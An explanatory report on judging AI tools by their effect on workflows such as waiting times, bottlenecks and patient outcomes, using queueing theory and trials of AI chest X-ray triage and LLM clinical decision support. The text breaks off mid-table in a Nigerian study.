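# Evaluating AI by its effect on the workflow, not by its individual outputs

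## Outputs, workflows and queues: the ideas needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now read X-rays, draft replies to customers and write software inside organisations that already have staff, rules and backlogs. Developers mostly test a model's outputs by giving it cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. An evaluator can also test the operation around the model by asking whether patients start treatment sooner, whether the backlog shrinks and how many hours staff work once the model is in use. The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Much of the explanation comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Green traces the field to A. K. Erlang's work on the Danish telephone system in 1904 in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*.

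### One case, from arrival to completion

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient for a chest X-ray because of a cough that won't clear. The hospital takes the image at 9 a.m. on Monday and adds it to a list of images waiting for a radiologist. Within a minute, an AI model marks it as suspicious. Nobody opens it until 3 p.m. on Wednesday, when a radiologist spends five minutes on it, agrees with the model and asks for a CT scan. The scanner's next free slot is the following Tuesday. The family doctor phones the patient with the result on the Friday after that.

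Output-level evaluation scores a model's individual answers, predictions or drafts against a reference. For this patient, that means checking Monday's mark against whether the image showed anything suspicious. A workflow outcome is a result of the whole process the model is used in, such as the days between X-ray and scan, the length of the radiologist's list, or the patient's recovery. The model was right on Monday, but if the radiologist reads images in order of arrival, the patient still gets her scan on the same Tuesday as she would have without the model.

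Service time is the time a worker spends on one case, excluding the time the case waits. Turnaround time is waiting plus service between a stated start and a stated end. Reading an image took five minutes of service time, and the turnaround time from image to radiologist's report was 54 hours. A tool that cut the reading to four minutes would directly save one minute of those 54 hours. Any larger gain has to come from shorter waits, because a radiologist who finishes each image sooner also reaches the later ones sooner.

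A workflow here is a sequence of tasks, each depending on the quality of those before it. In *A Paradigm Shift in ML Validation* (2023), Desai used roughly this definition to argue that researchers should test workflows instead of tasks. His example was knee imaging, where the usual scores for a model that outlines tissue on a scan correlated poorly with the tissue measurements clinicians wanted from it.

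*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of a working system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it (prompts, memory, tools, screens) and C is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees them. The paper gives the example of two imagined clinical tools built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Because M is the same in both, no test of M alone can tell the tools apart, however many cases are added. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend, and Vishwarupe and colleagues still want model tests for what those tests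 measure. The argument seems to apply more strongly to waiting times, since C then has to include how many staff are on shift and how many cases arrive.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials in which the procedure mattered more than the model. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The second trial used the same test cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the trials used written cases, so they could not measure waiting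 times. The scores still measure accuracy, though of a doctor and a model together.

Still, evaluators have mostly assessed individual outputs. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) cites a count by Meimandi and colleagues in which 83% of evaluations focused on technical correctness and 5% looked at behaviour over time.

### What the accuracy measures measure

When a model sorts cases into positive and negative, output-level evaluation usually uses a few proportions. They come from medical testing, but the "condition" a model is looking for can also be fraud or an urgent complaint.

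- Prevalence is the share of all cases that truly have the condition.
- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that truly have the condition.

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, work through the example of a prostate cancer marker tested in 2,162 men. It flagged 489 of the 499 men who had clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but cleared only 263 of the 1,663 who did not, a specificity of 16%. It flagged 1,889 men in all, so its positive predictive value was 26%. If a clinic sent every flagged man for a biopsy, its workload would include 1,400 biopsies on men without clinically significant cancer.

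Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, with some exceptions. Positive predictive value moves with prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The positive predictive value of a test can vary widely with how common the condition is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. When 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, 10,000 tests produce about 4 true and 200 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 2.0%. When 1,000 in 10,000 carry it, the same number of tests produces 800 true and 180 false alarms, a value of 81.6%.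 Somebody has to follow up each alarm, and there are nearly five times as many in the second setting. A hospital therefore cannot work out how many alarms its staff will face from a model's sensitivity and specificity alone.

### Arrivals, utilisation and Little's law

In queueing theory, a "customer" is whatever waits and a "server" is whoever or whatever provides the service. In Green's examples, X-ray images waiting for a reader are customers, and a bed is the server for an emergency patient who needs admission to the hospital.

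The arrival rate, written λ (lambda), is the average number of cases that arrive per unit of time. Utilisation, written ρ (rho), is the share of available working time that arriving work takes up. For a single worker, it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean service time. For example, four cases an hour at ten minutes each fill 40 minutes of every hour, so ρ is two thirds. Utilisation has to stay below 1, although managers often read high utilisation as a sign of efficiency. Otherwise, the backlog keeps growing until people give up and leave. This happens even when work exactly matches capacity, because a worker can't use the idle minutes of a quiet spell to handle cases that arrive in a busy one.

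Little's law connects the number of cases in a system with the time they spend there:

L = λW

L is the average number of cases present, and W is the average time each one stays. An emergency department with 10 arrivals an hour and an average stay of three hours holds 30 patients on average. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains the law physically: a person standing in line adds to the count while also accumulating waiting time. Suppose a department begins and ends a day empty, and a clerk adds up all the patient-hours in between. Dividing that total by the length of the day gives the average number of patients present, and dividing it by the number of patients gives the average stay. Both averages come from the same total, so the law needs no assumption about randomness or the order in which staff take the cases.

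An evaluator can use any two of the law's quantities to calculate the third, so a hospital that records arrivals and lengths of stay can work out its average number of patients without counting them. Bill Lovejoy, a University of Michigan researcher whom Little quotes, also uses the law to check hospital data, because people have often given him spreadsheets with inconsistent figures.

The law relates the averages for a period already on record, so it cannot predict how far W will fall when a new tool speeds up one step. That depends first on whether the step is the bottleneck, the one whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process. Little describes an emergency department with too few nurses, where the manager responds by adding doctors. Patients still wait for the nurses, and the extra doctors stand idle. Some of the doctors may help with the nurses' work, which can cause confusion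 and make matters worse.

### How long a case waits

A forecast needs assumptions. The simplest useful set has one worker, cases that arrive at random (one at a time, independently of each other, at a constant average rate) and nobody who gives up waiting. Little's law works for any boundary, so draw the boundary around the queue alone and let W be the mean wait before service begins. Then:

W = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × mean service time

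This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply in *Queue & AI* to offices where people check AI drafts. c² measures how much service times vary and equals their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every case takes the same time, and can be well above 1 if most cases are short and a few are very long.

The congestion factor, ρ/(1−ρ), rises slowly and then very fast. It is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Green calls the point where the curve turns upward the "elbow". The variability factor, (1+c²)/2, doubles the wait when c² goes from 0 to 1, and doubles it again when c² reaches 3. The last factor is mean service time. Because ρ also depends on it, cutting service time shortens the wait both directly and by reducing congestion.

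A new arrival waits for the cases already in line and for the rest of the case on the worker's desk. By Little's law there are on average λW cases in line, and together they need λW × mean service time, which is ρW. The worker is busy with probability ρ, and the case in hand then has an average of (1+c²)/2 × mean service time left. This remainder grows with c² because long cases take up more of the day, so a random arrival is more likely to land in the middle of a long case than a short one. Setting W equal to the sum of the two parts and solving for W gives the formula.

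In an example calculated for this report, c² = 1 and cases take 10 minutes on average, so the worker could finish six an hour if a case were always waiting.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | 1.3 |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 4.2 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes | 10.1 |

Raising arrivals from four to five an hour lengthens the mean wait from 20 minutes to 50. Suppose a tool cuts this worker's average case to nine minutes and leaves c² unchanged. The mean wait then drops from 50 minutes to 27 at five arrivals an hour, and from 20 to 13.5 at four. At one arrival an hour, it drops by less than half a minute. But if the tool also makes service times more uneven, raising c² to 3, the mean wait at five arrivals an hour is 54 minutes, which is longer than without the tool even though the average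 case is still faster.

Real operations break the assumptions in several ways. Green explains that larger teams have shorter waits at the same utilisation, so the single-worker figures overstate waits in a big department. Bursts of arrivals lengthen waits. The usual approximation for them replaces the 1 in (1+c²)/2 with a matching measure of how much the gaps between arrivals vary, which is 1 for random arrivals and larger for clustered ones. Arrival rates also vary with the calendar. In one surgical intensive care unit that Green describes, admissions ranged from 1.44 a day on Sundays to 4.40 on Fridays. A calculation from the weekly average gave a 39% chance that a patient would wait for a bed, which was too low for the middle of the week and too high for the days before it. Green recommends simulation for such cases.

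### How accuracy and workflow outcomes come apart

Accuracy affects the queue only through the time people end up spending, so it is not itself an input to the waiting formula. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that benchmark results do not translate one-to-one into the quantities that do affect the queue: how long review takes, how often an error survives it, and how much work the surviving errors cause. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that staff may still have to verify or redo even a correct output, which can turn an efficiency gain on paper into a burden.

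Staff habits are harder to put in a formula. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) discusses a model that ranks job applicants. The model's scores influence reviewers, but so does the order in which applications appear on the screen, and reviewers under pressure may settle for the names at the top. Holmes and colleagues add that evaluators can easily credit the model with effects that came from workload or incentives.

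An accurate model can therefore leave the workflow no better, or worse, in four ways:

- The model speeds up a step that is not the bottleneck, and cases reach the slow step sooner only to wait there longer.
- The gain depends on load, so a minute saved per case may shorten the wait a great deal in a busy department and hardly at all in a quiet one.
- Errors return as work, because a mistake that passes review comes back later as rework: a correction, a complaint or a second visit that takes up staff time.
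- People change how they work once the model is there, for instance by checking less, trusting the top of a list or sending in more cases.

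## Mapping the workflow and finding the bottleneck

Before it buys a model, a hospital can find out whether the model will speed up the bottleneck in its workflow. The usual method is process mapping, which hospitals borrowed from manufacturing. It requires little more than sticky notes, a stopwatch and the people who do the work. The evaluator lists and times every step and handover, looks for the step that limits the rest, and writes down how the model is supposed to change the final outcome.

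### Drawing and timing the map

*Process mapping*, a guide from NHS Education for Scotland, the training body of Scotland's National Health Service (NHS), starts with bringing together people who know different parts of the process. They agree on the first and last steps, put the tasks and decisions in order, and check the finished map together. They map the work as it happens now, which may differ from the written protocol. For a chest X-ray tool, the last step should be the diagnosis or the start of treatment, because a map that ends at the radiologist's report leaves out most of what the patient is waiting for.

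Handovers, where a case passes from one person or department to another, are easy to leave out of a workflow map. *The Handbook of Quality and Service Improvement Tools* (NHS Institute for Innovation and Improvement, 2010) maps a hospital clinic that tests the blood of patients on anticoagulants. In outline, somebody takes blood, a laboratory tests it and the clinic gives the patient the result. Between those steps, the sample waits for enough others to make a batch, the result waits for a second batch before it goes back to the clinic, and then it joins a queue there. Patients wait 60 to 90 minutes. A faster blood analyser would not remove any of those three waits.

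Each step needs a timestamp when work on the case starts and another when it ends. The gap between the end of one step and the start of the next is waiting. In an example from the NHS Institute, a patient spends six hours in a medical assessment unit and another hour getting an X-ray, but only 70 minutes of those seven hours add anything to the patient's care. *Using Lean Six Sigma techniques to improve efficiency in outpatient ophthalmology clinics* found that over 70% of the time in an eye clinic was waiting, based on two weeks of staff writing down when they started and finished with each patient. Some waiting is useful because a patient's condition can take time to become clear, so *Not all waits are equal*, a comparison of emergency departments, recorded whether each wait had a known reason.

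A first map doesn't need many cases. The NHS Institute recommends pulling the files of the last ten patients and writing down the dates of at most ten key stages. In its example, a bowel pathway under three consultants, the time from referral to treatment ranged from 21 to 167 days, which is enough to start discussing where the time goes. Large services can also use process mining, in which software reconstructs the map from event records. *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways* did this for 43,183 referrals at one site. It found that 27% of the patients whom staff had assigned to a treatment left the service before receiving it, a branch that people drawing a map from memory could easily miss.

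### Finding the limiting step

The simplest way to find the bottleneck is to look for the longest queue. *Improving patient flow through an eye clinic* describes patients lining up for the eyesight test while the next station stands idle, so the test is the bottleneck. This rule can mislead when the queue comes from habit. The NHS Institute describes a consultant who reported her CT scans once a week because she thought it was efficient, and whose patients waited up to nine days for a report. When she reported scans on the day she did them, waits stayed below two and a half days. She had enough time to report the same scans sooner, so the queue was not caused by a shortage of capacity.

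A safer check is to calculate how many cases each resource can handle. The table below, calculated for this report, uses the NHS Institute's timings for an endoscopy clinic. The numbers of rooms, staff and beds are assumptions, and so is having enough other nurses.

| Resource | Minutes per patient | Number available | Patients per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in nurse | 15 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Procedure room | 49 | 1 | 1.2 |
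| Endoscopist | 45 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Recovery bed | 45 | 2 | 2.7 |

The room is the bottleneck, although recovery is the longest single step. An AI tool that halved the check-in interview would not let the clinic see any more patients a day. Typing the report takes five of the room's 49 minutes, so a tool that wrote it instantly would raise capacity by about 11%. If the endoscopist instead typed the report in an office next door, capacity would rise by about 9%, because the endoscopist would then be the bottleneck.

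Staff can be wrong about which step limits them. At an Oxford hospital with 64 cancelled neurosurgery operations in three months, the neurosurgeon and the anaesthetists all believed they were the constraint, but it turned out to be beds. The hospital appointed a bed manager and cut the maximum number of planned patients from eleven a day to six, and the number of patients treated rose by 16%. I would not rely much on the 16% figure, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison and the hospital made two changes. Still, a model that helped the surgeons work faster would not have addressed the constraint.

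According to the NHS Institute, an improvement at the bottleneck lets more patients through, while an improvement after it shortens each patient's journey without raising the number seen. An improvement before the bottleneck tends only to lengthen the queue at the bottleneck. *The role of triage to reduce waiting times in primary health care* describes a pilot in South African clinics in which waiting moved from one step to another. The mean wait before the consultation fell from 69 minutes to 37, but the mean wait before a nurse took vital signs rose from 57 to 89, so the total stayed at about 126 minutes. An evaluator who timed only the wait for the consultation would have reported that triage nearly halved it and missed the increase at the earlier step.

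### The chain in the LungIMPACT trial

With the map in hand, the evaluator writes down the chain of events by which the model should change the final outcome, and attaches a measured interval to each link. The investigators of LungIMPACT, an English trial of AI triage for chest X-rays, did much of this in advance. Their entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), predicts that the AI will change the timing of the CT scan for people with suspicious X-rays, and therefore the timing of the diagnosis. In full, the chain runs as follows:

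1. The model flags a suspicious X-ray.
2. A radiologist or reporting radiographer (a radiographer with training in interpreting images) reports it sooner.
3. The patient has a CT scan sooner.
4. Doctors diagnose the cancer sooner.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) reports a trial that ran from July 2023 to December 2024 in five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. A program called qXR marked up every image, and whoever reported the image could see the marks. The investigators switched prioritisation on for some days and off for others, at random. When it was on, the program also sent an alert to the worklist for each suspected abnormality, so that staff could report it immediately. Because staff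 could see the marks on all days, the trial tested the effect of the alerts rather than the effect of using AI at all.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan (all) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (only those within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
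| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant, and it didn't carry through to the CT scan. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ, and no single trust showed an effect on CT or diagnosis.

The size of the first gain helps explain why. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 53 days (13 ÷ 1,272 hours). This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the medians of successive steps don't add up to the median of the whole, and the 53 days include many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Thirteen hours is about 7% of the eight-day figure. It is also the change across all X-rays, and the flagged ones may have gained more. But even an instant report would have removed only the 47 hours, or about two days, unless something later in the pathway also changed. Woznitza and colleagues had planned the trial around a ten-day cut in time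 to diagnosis.

The result for diagnosis is less precise than the one for scans. Doctors diagnosed 558 lung cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster with prioritisation to 16% slower, so the data are compatible with a true gain of several days. For scans within 14 days, the interval runs from 9% faster to 10% slower, which is less than a day in either direction.

Some of the longest delays were on the branch of the map where the radiologist's report was normal, so a faster report could not have helped. When the radiologist and the AI both found something abnormal, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days. For 53 patients with cancer, the AI marked an abnormality but the radiologist's report was normal, and the median was 106 days. For another 33, both were normal, and the median was 177 days. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases among the 53 in which the reporter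 had definitely made an error, so they should not all be counted as cancers that the AI caught and people missed.

### Why a faster report worked in radioX

An earlier trial without AI, radioX, had given the investigators good reason to expect more. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital to immediate or standard reporting. In the immediate sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left and could request a CT scan directly, and the hospital offered a same-day scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the standard sessions, a radiographer reported within 24 hours. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with standard reporting.

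The median turnaround time for reports was zero hours in the immediate sessions and one hour in the standard ones, yet diagnosis came a month sooner in the former. This is probably because the patient was still in the building when the report arrived. Once she has left, any follow-up needs a phone call, a booking and a second visit.

radioX is much weaker evidence than LungIMPACT, though. It took place in one hospital and included 49 cancers, 27 of them in the immediate group. The investigators had also planned to measure time to treatment, and reported time to diagnosis as the main outcome instead. In its favour, a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, although from only 11 cancers. The true effect may well be smaller than 31 days, but it would have to be very much smaller to match the two days in LungIMPACT.

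Woznitza and colleagues offer two explanations for the LungIMPACT result. One is that the faster report still came too late to change what happened next, since at 34 hours most patients had already gone home. The other is that the trusts lacked the capacity to report immediately and to arrange the scans and appointments that follow. Woznitza favours the second in a statement from his hospital's research centre, UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. He places the bottleneck in the steps after the report: telling the patient, arranging the CT and the clinic appointment, and holding the meeting where specialists discuss the case. National guidance asks for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Among all the X-rays in the trial, 477 led to a scan within 72 hours, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

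The two explanations call for different remedies. If timing is the problem, a hospital needs someone to look at flagged images while the patient waits. If capacity is the problem, that would only put patients in the CT queue sooner, and the hospital needs more scanner slots instead. LungIMPACT can't distinguish between the explanations, and neither can radioX, because it changed the timing and made same-day scans available at the same time.

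Staff in both arms of the trial were free to review images immediately, but they didn't have to. One could object that on the "on" days they should have had to review every flagged X-ray before the patient left, as in radioX. The registry entry even told patients that they might have to wait for a check and might get a CT that day, "if possible". Woznitza and colleagues reply that such a rule would change the pathway and have its own effect, so a faster diagnosis would have revealed little about the AI. They point to two earlier before-and-after evaluations with this problem. In one, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6, but the hospital had also redesigned the pathway when it introduced the AI.

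The reply seems right for a hospital considering adding alerts to its worklist and changing nothing else. For a hospital that plans to redesign the pathway, LungIMPACT leaves open the main question of whether AI adds anything once same-day CT is available. A trial could answer it by offering same-day CT in both arms and varying only the alerts. The AI might help by identifying the few patients who should stay, since no department can keep everyone waiting for a radiologist.

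In June 2026, the UK government announced £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), cites early data in which radiologists analysed scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Analysis is near the start of the chain, the same part that improved in LungIMPACT. The tools also act as a second reader, which LungIMPACT did not test, so the trial doesn't show that the money is wasted. But it does mean that saving four days on analysis can't be assumed to bring diagnosis forward by four days.

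### A clinic that mapped before choosing a tool

It is more useful to map the workflow before adding AI, as Chen, Cotton and colleagues (2026) did in *Workflow Bottlenecks and Staff Readiness in an NHS Emergency Urology Clinic*. They timed 80 patient journeys through a London walk-in clinic over two weeks in early 2023, before the clinic had any AI. The average visit lasted 2 hours 42 minutes, and 64% of that time came after the doctor's assessment had begun. A tool that only sorted patients at the door would have acted on the 36% before the assessment.

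Patients who needed tests such as an ultrasound or blood work stayed for 3 hours 17 minutes on average, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for other patients. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that a future AI tool should predict at triage which tests a patient will need, so staff can order them earlier. One of the researchers works at DemDx, which makes clinical decision software, but the suggestion follows from the timings.

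It's still a hypothesis. Patients who need tests probably have more complicated problems, so ordering the tests earlier would not save the whole 62 minutes. The 64% also combines the doctor's work, the tests and the waiting, and the bottleneck need not be in the part that takes the longest. Nurses told the researchers that one nurse handled both triage and procedures, and that triage stopped whenever she was busy with a catheter or a dressing. If she is the bottleneck, a tool that also sends her test requests could lengthen the queue for triage.

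### How timestamps mislead

The urology clinic's records were incomplete, as is common. They included information on tests for 51 of the 80 patients, and on whether a senior doctor had stepped in for only 40. Visits with a senior review lasted about half an hour longer, but with 12 patients in the comparison group, the difference was not statistically significant. That is too little data to rule out senior review as a cause of delay.

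Staff often enter times into the record after the event. *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, an analysis of a German registry, explains that admission times are usually accurate because staff enter insurance details and triage the patient on arrival, but the recorded discharge time may be when an administrator closes the file. In *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, vital signs took an average of 7.7 minutes to reach the record when staff typed them in, and 0.6 minutes when the equipment sent them automatically. If a department installed automatic recording together with an AI tool, its records could show patients moving several minutes faster even if their actual pace hadn't changed.

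Missing start times cause a different error. Many systems record when a radiologist signed a report but not when she opened the image. The evaluator then has only the interval from image to report and may call it all "reporting time". For the patient with a cough, nearly all of that interval was waiting. Without the start time, a tool that speeds up reading looks far more promising than it is.

Computer logs can fill some of the gaps. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared a records system's audit log with observers' notes for 101 clinic visits and found average differences of about a minute or less. The comparison covered events such as check-in and logging in, but not when the doctor entered the room. For steps that computers don't record, *Pragmatic considerations and approaches for measuring staff time as an implementation cost*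 lists time diaries and periodic observation, and warns that observation takes a lot of resources. Observing even a few dozen cases would show how far off the recorded times are, and whether the error is worse on busy days, when staff have the least time to type.

Even accurate timestamps can give the wrong interval. In LungIMPACT, the median time to CT was longer than the median time to diagnosis, which makes no sense if the scan leads to the diagnosis. The investigators had counted any later CT, even one after an unrelated emergency visit months afterwards. A manual check of the records showed that the trial X-ray had never triggered a scan more than 14 days later, so they repeated the analysis with that cut-off. But a cut-off can hide delays. If a new tool delayed some scans from day 12 to day 16, those scans would drop out of the data and the median could improve. Recording which X-ray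 led to which scan avoids the problem, and a hospital can start doing that before it introduces the tool.

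## Choosing which outcomes to measure

A workflow map shows more possible measures than an evaluation can use. For the chest X-ray tool, an evaluator could count correct marks, alerts that staff open, hours until the report, days until the CT scan or patients alive after five years. Two recent studies of AI assistants, in Kenya and Nigeria, measured several kinds of outcome in the same patients.

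### From the output to the final result

The possible outcomes range from output quality, through staff action and process time, to the final result. Outcomes closer to the final result matter more to the people the operation serves, but the model's effect on them is harder to detect.

- **Output quality** is whether the alert or draft was right. Little besides the model affects it, and reviewers can score many cases quickly, so small differences show up. But a correct alert that nobody reads is worth nothing.
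- **Staff action** is what people do with the output, such as changing a prescription. Some power goes because one clinician's cases resemble each other, so 100 cases from one clinician carry less information than one case from each of 100. More action isn't always better, either. *Implementation science*, an editorial about which studies that journal wants, gives the example of antidepressants, where more prescribing may mean worse care.
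- **Process time** is how long cases wait and how long staff spend on them. Patients and managers both notice it, but it also depends on staffing and arrivals. Everyone in a queue shares the same good or bad day, so an evaluator needs many days as well as many cases.
- **The final result** is what the operation exists for: the patient recovers, or the customer doesn't have to get in touch again. It has the most causes besides the model, and it is often rare. In LungIMPACT, 93,326 X-rays went into the analysis but only 558 lung cancers.

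Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a yes-or-no outcome, a study with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly this many cases in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

p₁ is the rate without the tool, and p₂ is the rate with it. The table, calculated for this report, assumes that the tool prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes in every row. The lower two starting rates are close to those in the Kenyan trial.

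| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Cases needed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the notes | 50% | 37.5% | 490 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | 21,600 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 109,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. They don't account for the similarity between one clinician's cases, and they are based on the assumption that a given percentage reduction in errors produces the same percentage reduction in hospitalisations. Some patients would go to hospital even after faultless care, so preventing a quarter of the errors would prevent less than a quarter of the hospitalisations.

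### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, treat the patients. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), to read an officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The investigators randomised 103 officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

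| Rung | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output quality | Red alerts that experts judged definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 92% |
| Staff action | Red alerts that officers followed fully / partly / not at all | 20% / 57% / 23% |
| Staff action | Experts' rating of the treatment plan | Better with the tool, adjusted odds ratio 1.71 |
| Process time | Median consultation | 11 minutes in both groups |
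| Final result | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups, and 1 means no difference. If half the plans written without the tool reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 63% of the plans written with it did. The ratings of diagnoses and of the notes as a whole improved by similar amounts. The experts rated 2,000 consultations, and the gains were far too large to be explained by chance.

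Treatment failure covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, patients who needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems ranging from a wrong prescription to a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and experts who didn't know which group a patient was in judged the reported events. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

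Part of the explanation may be that officers left so much good advice unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases and thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow a red alert were clinically justified in only 28% of them. The trial can't show how many treatment failures full compliance would have prevented, if any.

An earlier quality-improvement study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), also found clearer gains in the notes than in how patients felt. It compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the same clinics, where half the officers had AI Consult. Physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in that group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other, a difference that could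 easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the ratio is 0.77, which favours the tool.

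Because the investigators randomised officers instead of patients, some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without. At the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison blames the tool for it. An example calculated for this report shows how that can reverse a result:

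| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Failures at both | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic and worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it fits their finding that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but it depends on a statistical model that had fewer than two failures per officer (196 across 103 officers) from which to estimate how officers differ.

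The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

A much smaller effect could still be worth having. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8 in model fees, plus the cost of training, software and staff time. The trial was too small to distinguish a benefit that modest from no benefit.

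Hospitalisations and deaths would be more convincing outcomes than a broad category like treatment failure, but only 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other were hospitalised or died. Simulations after the first results suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend the trial. The last row of the first table gives a similar number. Applying the 50% allowance for clustering that the investigators used in their planning would raise that number to about 164,000. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would have enough patients, but somebody would have to get each one's consent and phone them afterwards.

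### Three judges of the same care plans

The experts who rated the Kenyan notes hadn't examined the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by having different judges assess the same care plans from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 visits, a community health worker examined the patient, wrote a plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors did the same for 59 of the patients, using only written records. Research staff also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

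| Judge | Original plans with an error | Change after the LLM's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Physicians on site, same 59 patients | 93% | 4 points lower, could be chance |
| Physicians on site, 450 patients | 64% | 1 point lower, could be chance |

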